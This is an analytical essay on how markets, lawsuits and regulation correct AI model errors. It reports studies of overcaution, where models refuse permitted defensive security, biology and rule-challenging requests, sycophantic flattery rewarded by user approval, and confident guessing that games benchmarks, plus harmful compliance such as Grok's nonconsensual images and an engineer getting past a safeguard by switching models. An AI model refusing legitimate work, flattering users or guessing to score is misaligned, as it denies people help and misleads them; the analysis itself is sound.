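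The restriction itself stayed in place, although Willison wanted Anthropic to drop it. Customers may have little leverage over this. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that Anthropic has legitimate reasons to stop others from using Fable 5 to develop frontier models, but notes that the motive may be competition as well as safety. If a rival laboratory cancels its subscription in protest, Anthropic loses a customer but may also slow a competitor.

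### Refusals that hurt outsiders more than the customer

Even a visible refusal can persist if the customer loses little from it. If a model refuses to help a hospital's security engineer fix a vulnerability, the engineer may lose an afternoon, but patients can lose much more if attackers get in before it is fixed.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) refuse this kind of work. It used 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders who had permission to do what they were asking about. Vague or deflecting answers counted as refusals, as did outright ones.

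The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, ranging from 6.6% for Llama to 19.5% for Claude. The rate was much higher for some of the most important tasks. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (making its settings more secure), 34.3% about analysing malware, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% about responding to an incident. They refused none about analysing logs, a task that defenders can usually describe without mentioning an attack.

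Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Defenders can't easily avoid these words, because they have to describe the attack they are trying to stop.

Defenders who said they had permission were refused more often, for example when they wrote that they were on the "blue team", the usual name for the defending side.

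| Share of requests refused | No statement of permission | Statement of permission |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 11.6% | 21.8% |
| Requests with attack-related words | 28.7% | 50.0% |

The 50% figure is very rough because the published percentages imply that only about ten requests contained both attack-related words and a statement of permission. But when the researchers removed these statements from requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that models have learned to associate claims of permission with attempts to trick them. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, adds that models were somewhat more willing to help when a defender described damage that had already happened.

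These rates probably overstate how often the models refuse. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, but helpful answers also contain such phrases, including warnings that something "could be used for" harm. In a check of 200 answers, the search classified 50% as refusals, while human readers classified 35% that way. Newer models may also behave differently. The 2.72 ratio doesn't prove that the words alone caused the refusals, because requests that contain them may also involve riskier tasks.

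A model has good reason not to trust a claim of permission, since an attacker can type the same sentence. But refusing more often when people explain themselves penalises honest users for giving context. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, similarly found that three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for exactly the same actions with a different introduction.

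Linder and colleagues propose that developers judge the technical content of a request instead. Developers would weigh how much an answer would contribute to an attack, and how harmful that attack could be, against how much the answer could improve security and how often legitimate users need such help. The defensive benefit adds up across many users, while a small number of skilled attackers account for much of the risk.

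An AI developer that considers only its revenue will undercount the defensive benefit. Suppose a refusal wastes $200 of an engineer's time at a company and delays a repair, which raises the chance of a break-in by one in a thousand. A break-in would cost the company $1 million and its 100,000 customers $50 each. The expected cost of the refusal is therefore $1,200 to the company and $5,000 to its customers, but the company would pay the developer at most $1,200 to avoid it. These figures are invented, but the same gap arises when an AI refuses to help a biologist with an experiment that would have helped patients.

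Outsiders also benefit when a model refuses to help an attacker, so a developer that ignores outsiders could build a model that refuses too little rather than too much. Fear of blame may still make developers err towards refusing too much, as it can make officials too cautious about approving drugs. Investigators may be able to trace an attack to the model that helped with it, but they are unlikely to trace a break-in to a refusal that delayed a security repair.

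Some defenders do find another model. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in their own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights that can run on any company's servers. This is a single account, and the engineer doesn't mention cancelling a subscription. If other customers do the same, they could keep paying a developer while using other models for the security work its model refuses.

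### Users who bring in little revenue

Fixing a wrongful refusal can cost as much when it affects a thousand users as when it affects a million. Suppose a model wrongly refuses medical questions in a language with 2,000 subscribers, each worth $200 a year in profit, and 5% of them leave because of the refusals. The developer loses $20,000 a year. If collecting examples in that language, retraining the model and testing it would cost $100,000, the developer will probably not fix the error. The same error among a million subscribers would cost the developer $10 million a year. The small group has even less influence if its members would stay despite the refusals, since, as Spence showed, a firm responds to customers who are close to leaving.

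Academic scientists' value to the public far exceeds what they pay. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic offered research laboratories 10,000 seats on a one-year plan, with standard seats free and premium seats at $15 a month, but researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to its Opus models. A laboratory with free seats has no paid subscription to cancel, so it can't put much pressure on Anthropic by leaving.

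Low revenue may not be the main reason for this limit, though. Anthropic gives away subscriptions, so it evidently wants scientists to use its models, and it attributes the limit to the risk that someone could use the same research to cause harm. The missing condition in this case may be a safe way to fix the problem.

People who want to get around an unjust rule may also have little commercial influence. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested how models respond when such people ask for help. The researchers used an AI model to write 1,290 requests for help with breaking a rule, then sent them to 18 configurations of models from seven families. Some of the rules were fair, while others were unjust or absurd, came from an authority with no right to impose them, were applied unfairly, or allowed for a justified exception. One example of the latter group is a housing policy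 that discriminates against families.

The models gave usable help with only 24.6% of requests to break rules that did not deserve obedience. They helped with 4.2% of requests to break fair rules, so they did distinguish between the two to some extent. Many of the requests called for information that could be dangerous in itself, but the models still withheld help from 59.6% of those that did not. In more than half of their refusals to help break bad rules, they discussed the reasons for doubting the rule.

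The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it didn't enable the user to do what they had asked for help with, even if it offered sympathy or suggested a legal route. Some users would be better off with that advice than with help breaking the rule. The requests were also artificial, so the study doesn't show how often real users meet such refusals or how much revenue those users bring in.

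It does show what customers would find if they switched. The GPT-5.4 models helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of the requests about bad rules, while Grok 4 helped with 58% of them but also with 33.5% of requests to break fair rules. A tenant who moved to Grok 4 would be more likely to get help against a discriminatory landlord, but someone trying to evade a reasonable safety rule would also be more likely to get help. If customers simply choose the model that refuses least, they reward permissiveness and give developers no reason to improve a model's judgement about which rules are fair. Switching helps even less where the law requires every local developer to refuse requests on a subject, as with some political topics in China.

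Pattison and colleagues also describe a harm to people who never use the models. People have traditionally shared advice on dealing with bad rules in public forums, where anyone can read it. If they ask a chatbot privately instead, and it refuses, no new advice is added to the forums.

### Trusted access as a remedy

Trusted access, in which a developer checks who a user is, could solve several of these problems. The developer can then help a defender without also helping an attacker who types the same words, and can serve a small profession without changing the safeguards for everyone else.

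Anthropic has quickly expanded access for security work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported in June that about 200 organisations would get access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with looser safeguards. By October, individuals could apply too. As of early December, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access.

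| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Malware analysis, incident response, checking for vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to test them | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
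| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Individual applicants need a paid plan and government photo identification, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic keeps participants' data by default to look for misuse. Defense Access also requires multi-factor authentication, which must be phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026. Red Team Access also requires organisations to carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two testers with suitable certificates and can show recent work.

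These requirements exclude people on the free plan, new firms and anyone without suitable identity documents. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification*, the company doesn't accept student cards, digital driving licences or temporary paper documents. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page says the company also considers an applicant's legal environment and whether someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A careful defender could therefore be denied access because of where they work or whom they work for.

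Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission for each service it offers to clients, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. These limits affect clinics, schools and other small organisations that rely on outside firms for their security.

The effort of applying can also put off people whose work mainly benefits others. Suppose a volunteer who maintains free software would need eight hours to apply and meet the security requirements, but access would save five hours a year. The volunteer may reasonably decide not to apply, even if thousands of companies depend on the software.

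OpenAI runs a similar programme for security work. *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that individuals and organisations can apply but that approval is not automatic. OpenAI has apparently turned away a customer who wanted to pay. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on the company's forum, an applicant wrote that a failed identity check was the only obstacle to buying a large plan for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Support replied that staff could not override the result and that the applicant could not retry or appeal.

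In another thread, *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi described repeatedly failing identity verification despite being certified to find and report security flaws for rewards. One user suspected that the check didn't work in some regions, while another had failed on Windows and Android but succeeded on an Apple device. A few forum posts can't show how common such failures are, but they suggest that a faulty identity check can exclude a legitimate user as effectively as a faulty classifier, and the user may not be able to tell what went wrong.

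Access for biologists is narrower. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* accepts only organisations. It asks them to confirm that they have controls against misuse by their own staff, including a named person who monitors access. They must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over use that broke the terms. OpenAI can end their access at its sole discretion without a refund. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers". A university with lawyers and a biosafety office can meet such conditions much more easily than an independent researcher.

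Strict conditions may be justified for biology, where a single wrong approval could do enormous harm. But the developer decides who qualifies, and applicants have little recourse if it is too cautious. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* makes a related point about Anthropic's early release of Mythos to selected companies and government agencies, which gave them time to repair their systems. They got that time because one company chose to act responsibly, and no lasting system would make another company do the same.

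Trusted access could even weaken the pressure to fix the standard model. Large security firms and drug companies are among the customers best able to explain a wrongful refusal and threaten to leave. Once they have a version with looser safeguards, they have less reason to complain about the standard one. Its remaining users include those who were rejected, couldn't apply or didn't think applying was worth the effort, and the developer loses little revenue if they leave. A regulator that looked only at complaints from major customers could conclude that the market had corrected the error, even if the refusal rate for everyone else had not changed.

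## Why customers seldom punish harmful compliance

A man uses a chatbot to write messages that trick pensioners into revealing their bank details, and he renews his subscription because the messages work. The pensioners lose money, but they aren't the developer's customers and will probably never learn which model wrote the messages. If the developer retrained the model to refuse such requests, it would lose his subscription and might annoy marketers whose harmless requests look similar. On revenue alone, the developer is slightly better off leaving the error in place.

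The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms affect many people, appear late or are hard to trace. A developer that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less cautious rival. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compares AI with early commercial aviation, where airlines with expensive aircraft and thin profit margins sometimes cut corners on safety. But it acknowledges that evidence on AI companies is scarce, so the argument rests mostly on economic theory.

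Customers sometimes protect strangers by protecting themselves. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) uses the example of a self-driving car, whose failure could injure its passengers as well as pedestrians and other drivers. Buyers concerned for their own safety push the maker towards a car that is also safer for pedestrians. Such self-interest rarely discourages harmful compliance, because the person who gets the help is usually in no danger from it. Help with cyberattacks is a partial exception, since a developer's business customers may be among the targets.

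### A developer that counts only its own share of the harm

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that can sell an AI product to *N* people over two periods. The product is worth *v* to each user, after subtracting any harm the user expects to suffer from it. The developer has no competitors, so it can charge the full *v*. Each extra user causes an expected harm *h* to every person in the population and to the developer, for example through fraud or cyberattacks.

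The developer counts only the harm that it suffers itself, so it releases the product to everyone immediately if

*h* ≤ *v*.

An immediate release is best for society only if

(*N* + 1) × *h* ≤ *v*.

Suppose a product is worth $100 to each of 999 people, and each extra user causes $1 of expected harm to each of them and to the developer. One more sale earns the developer $100 and costs it $1, but the total expected harm is $1,000. An immediate release would be best for society only if each extra user caused each person 10 cents of expected harm or less.

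If *h* is between 10 cents and $100, society would be better off if the developer first tried the product on a limited number of people to find out how harmful it is. The developer skips the trial because it expects to profit without one. Guerreiro and colleagues call these trials beta testing and, for simplicity, include red teaming in the term.

A developer that expects *h* to exceed *v* does run a trial, but it exposes too many people. Let *κ* be the number of users needed to be certain of learning the risks. If the chance that a trial with *m* users reveals them is √(*m*/*κ*), the best size for the trial is

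*m* = (*Λ* × *N*)² / (4*κ*),

up to a maximum of *κ*. Here *Λ* is the value of the information per person, divided by the cost of adding one more user to the trial. The developer leaves out the harm to everyone else, which makes the trial look cheaper and its *Λ* too high. If its *Λ* is twice society's, it will include four times as many people as it should.

A regulator could instead charge the developer for all the damage to other people after it happens. In the model, this works perfectly if the developer and the public agree about the risks. But developers may be more optimistic than the public. Suppose the developer in the example thinks each sale will do only 5 cents of harm per person. It expects to pay about $50 in charges on a $100 sale, so it releases the product, even though the public expects each sale to do $999 of damage to other people.

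Limited liability weakens these charges further, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million, but the developer expects to pay only $10 million. It will release the product for a profit of $50 million, even though the expected damage is twice that.

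Charging developers in advance for expected damage would avoid some of these problems, but the regulator would have to adjust each charge for the developer's optimism. Developers would then pretend to be pessimistic in order to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore want the regulator to control the release, either by approving the product immediately or by requiring a trial with a maximum number of users. Based on the trial's results, it would then allow a full release or make the developer withdraw the product. In the model, this works regardless of what the developer believes or how little it could pay. The UK's financial regulator has similarly let firms try new products on limited groups of customers since 2015.

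The model favors regulation by assuming that the regulator has no running costs and judges risk exactly as the public does. Trials with ordinary users would also miss rare misuse. If one user in a million would try to build a biological weapon, a trial with 10,000 users has only about a 1% chance of including such a person. Finding that danger would require red teaming, and the model does not show how much red teaming a developer would do.

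### Which harms lawsuits can deter

Lawsuits could make harmful compliance expensive for developers, but they work better for some harms than for others. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that help decide between lawsuits and regulation: whether firms or the government know more about the risk, whether a firm could pay for all the harm it does, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each approach costs to administer.

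Differences in knowledge and administrative costs partly favour lawsuits over regulation. A developer usually knows its model better than the government does, although the government may know more about weapons. Courts also deal only with harms that somebody complains about, whereas a regulator has to test models that may never hurt anyone.

The other two factors depend on the harm. A woman who finds a fake sexual image of herself may be able to discover which model made it, and its developer can probably afford to compensate her. The pensioners can't identify the model that wrote the messages. Investigators might trace an engineered pandemic to a model, but no developer could pay for the damage. Even when victims know which model was involved, responsibility may be divided between its developer, the company that built the app and the user, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

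*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators know too little about the risks and firms may avoid paying for the harm they do. An AI regulator therefore has reason to test for harmful compliance even where victims can sue. If it can't test for everything, it should start with harms that courts handle badly, such as help with biological weapons or untraceable fraud.

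### How 52 models answered dangerous biology questions

If customers punish over-refusal but not harmful compliance, most models should answer harmless questions, while their handling of dangerous ones should vary with how cautious each developer is. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured both behaviors with 542 biology prompts written by fifteen specialists with doctorates. Each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review.

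| Set of prompts | Number | Typical subject | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Getting around the safety screening of DNA orders | Almost nobody |
| Dual-use research | 149 | General methods of engineering viruses | Verified researchers |
| Related biology | 144 | Ordinary biology and basic facts about risky subjects | Everyone |

The researchers sent each prompt ten times to 52 models from ten developers, mostly using publicly available versions. Three AI graders voted on whether each answer contained what the user had asked for. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer, while general information that avoided the question counted as a refusal. The table combines the two sets of dangerous prompts because a model should refuse both when an ordinary user sends them.

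| Model | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.20 (first test) | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | 98–100% |
| GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | 47.1% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6% | 98–100% |

The 52 models refused between under 10% and almost 100% of dangerous prompts. They answered between about 75% and 100% of harmless prompts, and most answered more than 98%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary by the organisation behind the test, calls over-refusal of legitimate science a "minority failure mode".

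This fits the principle, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A model with no biology safeguards answers nearly everything, including harmless questions, without any pressure from customers. DeepSeek-V3.1's high score on harmless prompts therefore doesn't show that customers corrected anything. Better evidence would come from developers that had built strict safeguards and then made them more precise. The strictest models in the test, all from Anthropic, also refused the most harmless prompts.

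The range of scores also depends on the prompts. Ten of the 24 harmless themes were close to dangerous subjects, and the over-refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 were concentrated there. More of these borderline prompts would have produced a wider range. Cui and colleagues found a much wider range with their hardest harmless requests.

Developers may also have had good reasons to protect some models less. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused 41.1% of the dangerous prompts. Anthropic puts its strongest safeguards on its most capable models, whose answers would be more useful to an attacker. Many of the other low scores came from old or small models.

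Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, all had refusal rates in the lower half of the range. GPT-oss 120B refused more of the dangerous prompts than any other open-weight model, but it still answered more than half. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can run a safety classifier on every request, but it can't force people who download a model to use one. The gap between open and closed models is therefore partly due to what developers can control.

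Scores also changed within weeks. When the researchers repeated the test on four models in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of dangerous prompts, up from 45.5%, apparently because Google had added a filter. GPT-5.5's refusal rate had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at about 95%. Results on harmless prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points for any of the four. Developers can evidently raise or lower how often a model refuses dangerous requests without ordinary biology students noticing much difference.

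Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one dangerous theme, which the researchers kept secret for safety. The theme also accounted for more than 40% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered. This gap is hard to explain unless customers seldom punish harmful compliance. No customer had a reason to complain about it, and it was found by specialists who were looking for dangerous answers.

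A careful developer might also get little credit for its caution. In the test, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts at least some of the time. A developer that refuses these prompts still annoys biologists, while an attacker can use another model. Refusing may protect more than this implies, because the test didn't check whether answers were correct or would help anyone in a laboratory. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' overall performance on virology-related laboratory work.

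### Grok's sexualised images

Some developers do face consequences for harmful compliance. The most prominent example is Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes how Grok offered image generation and editing to all its users in December 2025. By January, people were using it to make realistic sexual images of others, mostly women, without their consent. Researchers warned that some of the images appeared to show children.

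Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and other countries opened or widened investigations. In response, the company limited image generation and editing to paying customers. Virginia, which sued in November 2026, argues that the change did not stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable". It also says users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website after X, Musk's social media platform, announced further restrictions.

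The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly to tighten its protections and blames "bad actors" for misusing the tool. It has also sued one of them, a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

As far as the record shows, governments and publicity forced the changes. Rankin reports no loss of subscribers, and some customers may have chosen Grok because it was permissive. According to Virginia, most major developers had designed their products so they could not make sexualised images, while xAI stripped out standard safeguards and advertised a "spicy mode" to attract users. If a court accepts this, customers failed to punish harmful compliance, and xAI also used it to win them.

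Existing law also fits the harm awkwardly. Virginia and Oregon sued under consumer protection statutes, and Virginia's case depends partly on the company having misled consumers about its safeguards. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, so 10,000 violations would cost $25 million. But the penalty is for wronging consumers, and the person in a picture may never have used Grok or X.

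The Grok case was also unusually easy to detect. Users posted the images on a public platform owned by the same group of companies, so everybody could see both the harm and its source. Even so, the two lawsuits came almost a year after the tool's launch. People who get help with a phishing message or a pathogen get it in a private conversation, so a scandal may follow only long after the damage, or not at all.

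A developer's record on one subject is also weak evidence about its record on another. In the BioTIER test, Grok 4.20 initially refused more of the dangerous biology prompts than any model outside the Claude family, so a regulator that tested only biology would have had little warning of the image scandal.

### Moonshot's weaker hacker

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, reduced a dangerous ability in its model before any comparable scandal. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that Moonshot did not want to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability".

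Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have made. A user who wanted more help with hacking could turn to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, which scored 85.7%.

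Moonshot's decision is evidence that a developer may limit harmful compliance without being legally required to, but it doesn't do much to show that customers demanded the limit. Most programmers want a model that writes good code, and Moonshot kept that ability, so the limit probably cost it little revenue. The customers most likely to notice were those doing security work, and they would have wanted a less restricted model.

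Governments were already paying attention to Kimi K3 and its developer, Moonshot. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that, in a joint test by the British and American government institutes, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The White House had also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a US official alleged the company had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

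A week before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware. Moonshot had probably chosen the model's training data before then, but it may have expected new rules. Nobody outside the company can tell how much it was responding to governments and how much to its own view of the danger.

Moonshot had another reason to act early. It can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so it can't wait for a scandal before adding a safeguard. This also limits the scheme that Guerreiro and colleagues propose, which assumes that a developer can withdraw a product after a trial. The developer of an open-weight model would have to run the trial on its own servers before publishing the weights.

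### Whether reputation and industry standards are enough

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that developers have strong enough reasons to police themselves. Lyons's example is Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from the public without any government order after finding that it could exploit software vulnerabilities across the digital economy. Lyons expects reputation and commercial interest to produce similar caution elsewhere, lawsuits to reinforce it, and industry standards to develop from experience.

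Lyons also doubts that government approval would work. A drug has fixed chemical properties, but a language model can receive an almost unlimited range of requests, so a certificate of safety could give false reassurance. Large companies can afford approval more easily than start-ups, and uniform requirements would leave developers fewer ways to compete.

Mythos is a favourable example for this argument because its potential hacking victims included banks, software companies and other businesses that buy AI models, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to protect them. The women in Grok's images had no such commercial influence over xAI. The studies of corporate misconduct showed the same difference between harm to customers and harm to outsiders.

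Business buyers could still put pressure on developers if they feared being blamed for a model's answers. A bank doesn't want its customer service chatbot to explain how to launder money. But it can add a filter to its own chatbot, which doesn't change the same model's answers elsewhere. Buyers also have other worries, such as whether a model might send their own data to its developer. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes a warning to organisations about this risk in open-weight models of uncertain origin.

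Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing harm to outsiders, because they would have to pay the claims. They could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. But in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers can't price the risk until the law makes clear who is liable. They also see limits to industry standards. American railways agreed on time zones and track gauges without the government, but those were technical problems that every company wanted to solve. Voluntary safety standards bind only the companies that accept them, so a careful developer can still lose business to a careless one.

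Hadfield and Freedman propose combining the two approaches. The government would decide which outcomes developers must achieve, for example on biological risk, and license competing private organisations to test for them. A developer that passed could use the result in its defence if sued. A bill in Ohio would have courts presume that such a developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Insurers could offer lower premiums to developers that passed, and large buyers could insist on the test. Harmful compliance would then have a commercial cost, which it mostly lacks now.

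Testers that developers chose and paid would still have a reason to be lenient. The government could revoke a lenient tester's licence, but only if it noticed, so it would still need to test some models itself.

Lyons's objection about cost is strongest against a rule requiring every developer to get approval before releasing a model. A government institute that tested only the most capable models for harmful compliance would cost a start-up almost nothing. It could also find errors that haven't yet damaged anybody's reputation, such as the dangerous biology theme that most developers had missed.

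## Errors that users reward or cannot detect

Customers correct an error only if they notice it and dislike it enough to leave. Many users enjoy flattery, confident falsehoods and emotional dependence, or never notice them. A regulator that sorted errors by whom they harm would still leave all three to customers, as it would over-refusal, because they mostly harm the person using the model.

### How training on approval produces flattery

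Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users or praises them when it should correct them. Training can cause this. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, the developer scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

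Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 10% of the total score, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. If approval makes up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer scores higher whenever approval makes up more than a third of the total, so a developer can unintentionally end up with a model that flatters users.

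OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. In April 2025 the company released an update that combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

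OpenAI's automated tests of the update had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said that was "the wrong call".

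OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Users' reactions helped to cause the error and then helped to correct it. The fast correction counts in favour of the market, but conditions were unusually good because the flattery was extreme and people could compare the model with the one they had used a few days earlier. Such obvious flattery can also put people off. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophancy lowered trust when the model was also very friendly, because users found it inauthentic. Users get none of these warning signs from a model that has always flattered them a little.

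### How much users prefer a flatterer

Milder flattery remained common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on requests for personal advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. On average the models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of the chosen posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

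The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again. Participants often described flattering models as "objective" or "honest", so they had not noticed the error they were rewarding. Some of the harm may also reach the other person in the conflict. When participants wrote to that person, 50% of those who had talked to the flattering model apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had talked to the critical one.

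Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve sycophancy, and suggest that regulators require tests for it before release. But their experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version. They also measured whether people intended to come back, and people who intend to come back may not pay to do so.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to flatter to different degrees, and the default had no special instructions. On one set of survey questions, the default version agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time and the accuracy-first version 54.8%, where 50% would be neutral. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended with the right one 81.9% of the time,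 compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the most flattering version.

Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They gave the accurate version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. The versions told to flatter scored no better than the default. If customers behave like these participants, a developer would lose approval by making its model franker and gain none by making it more flattering, so the market would keep flattery roughly at its current level.

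The accurate version may also have seemed colder. If so, a developer could avoid the penalty by making a frank model warmer. Cheng and colleagues varied warmth separately from content in one experiment, and people still preferred the flattering content, so tone is probably not the whole explanation.

Researchers at Meta doubt that people favour flattery as strongly as these experiments suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the winning answer was more agreeable than the loser in 28% of comparisons, less agreeable in 20% and equally agreeable in the rest. In a collection designed to capture values across five countries, the difference between the first two shares was only 1.5 percentage points. Much of the preference for agreement was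 also reasonable, because the user had said something true.

The two collections differed most when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships. In those cases, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while the international annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The researchers suggest that Arena voters may choose what they like, while the annotators may judge answers more deliberately. Customers probably resemble the Arena voters, so a developer that follows its customers' preferences would have more reason to flatter than one that pays people to think about each answer.

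Features customers want can also make flattery worse. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A customer may value a model that remembers her, and a rival without her profile will seem less useful, so personalisation could make her less likely to leave even as it increases flattery.

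### Why models guess

Language models also invent facts, such as dates, quotations and court cases, and state them confidently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A model can learn spelling from text because spelling follows patterns, but it can't infer a stranger's birthday from patterns. The researchers argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

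Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance of being right. On 100 questions where it has a 20% chance of being right, a model that always guesses scores about 20 points and produces about 80 falsehoods, while one that always admits ignorance scores zero. Guessing also helps to sell the product, because developers advertise their benchmark scores and customers use them to compare models.

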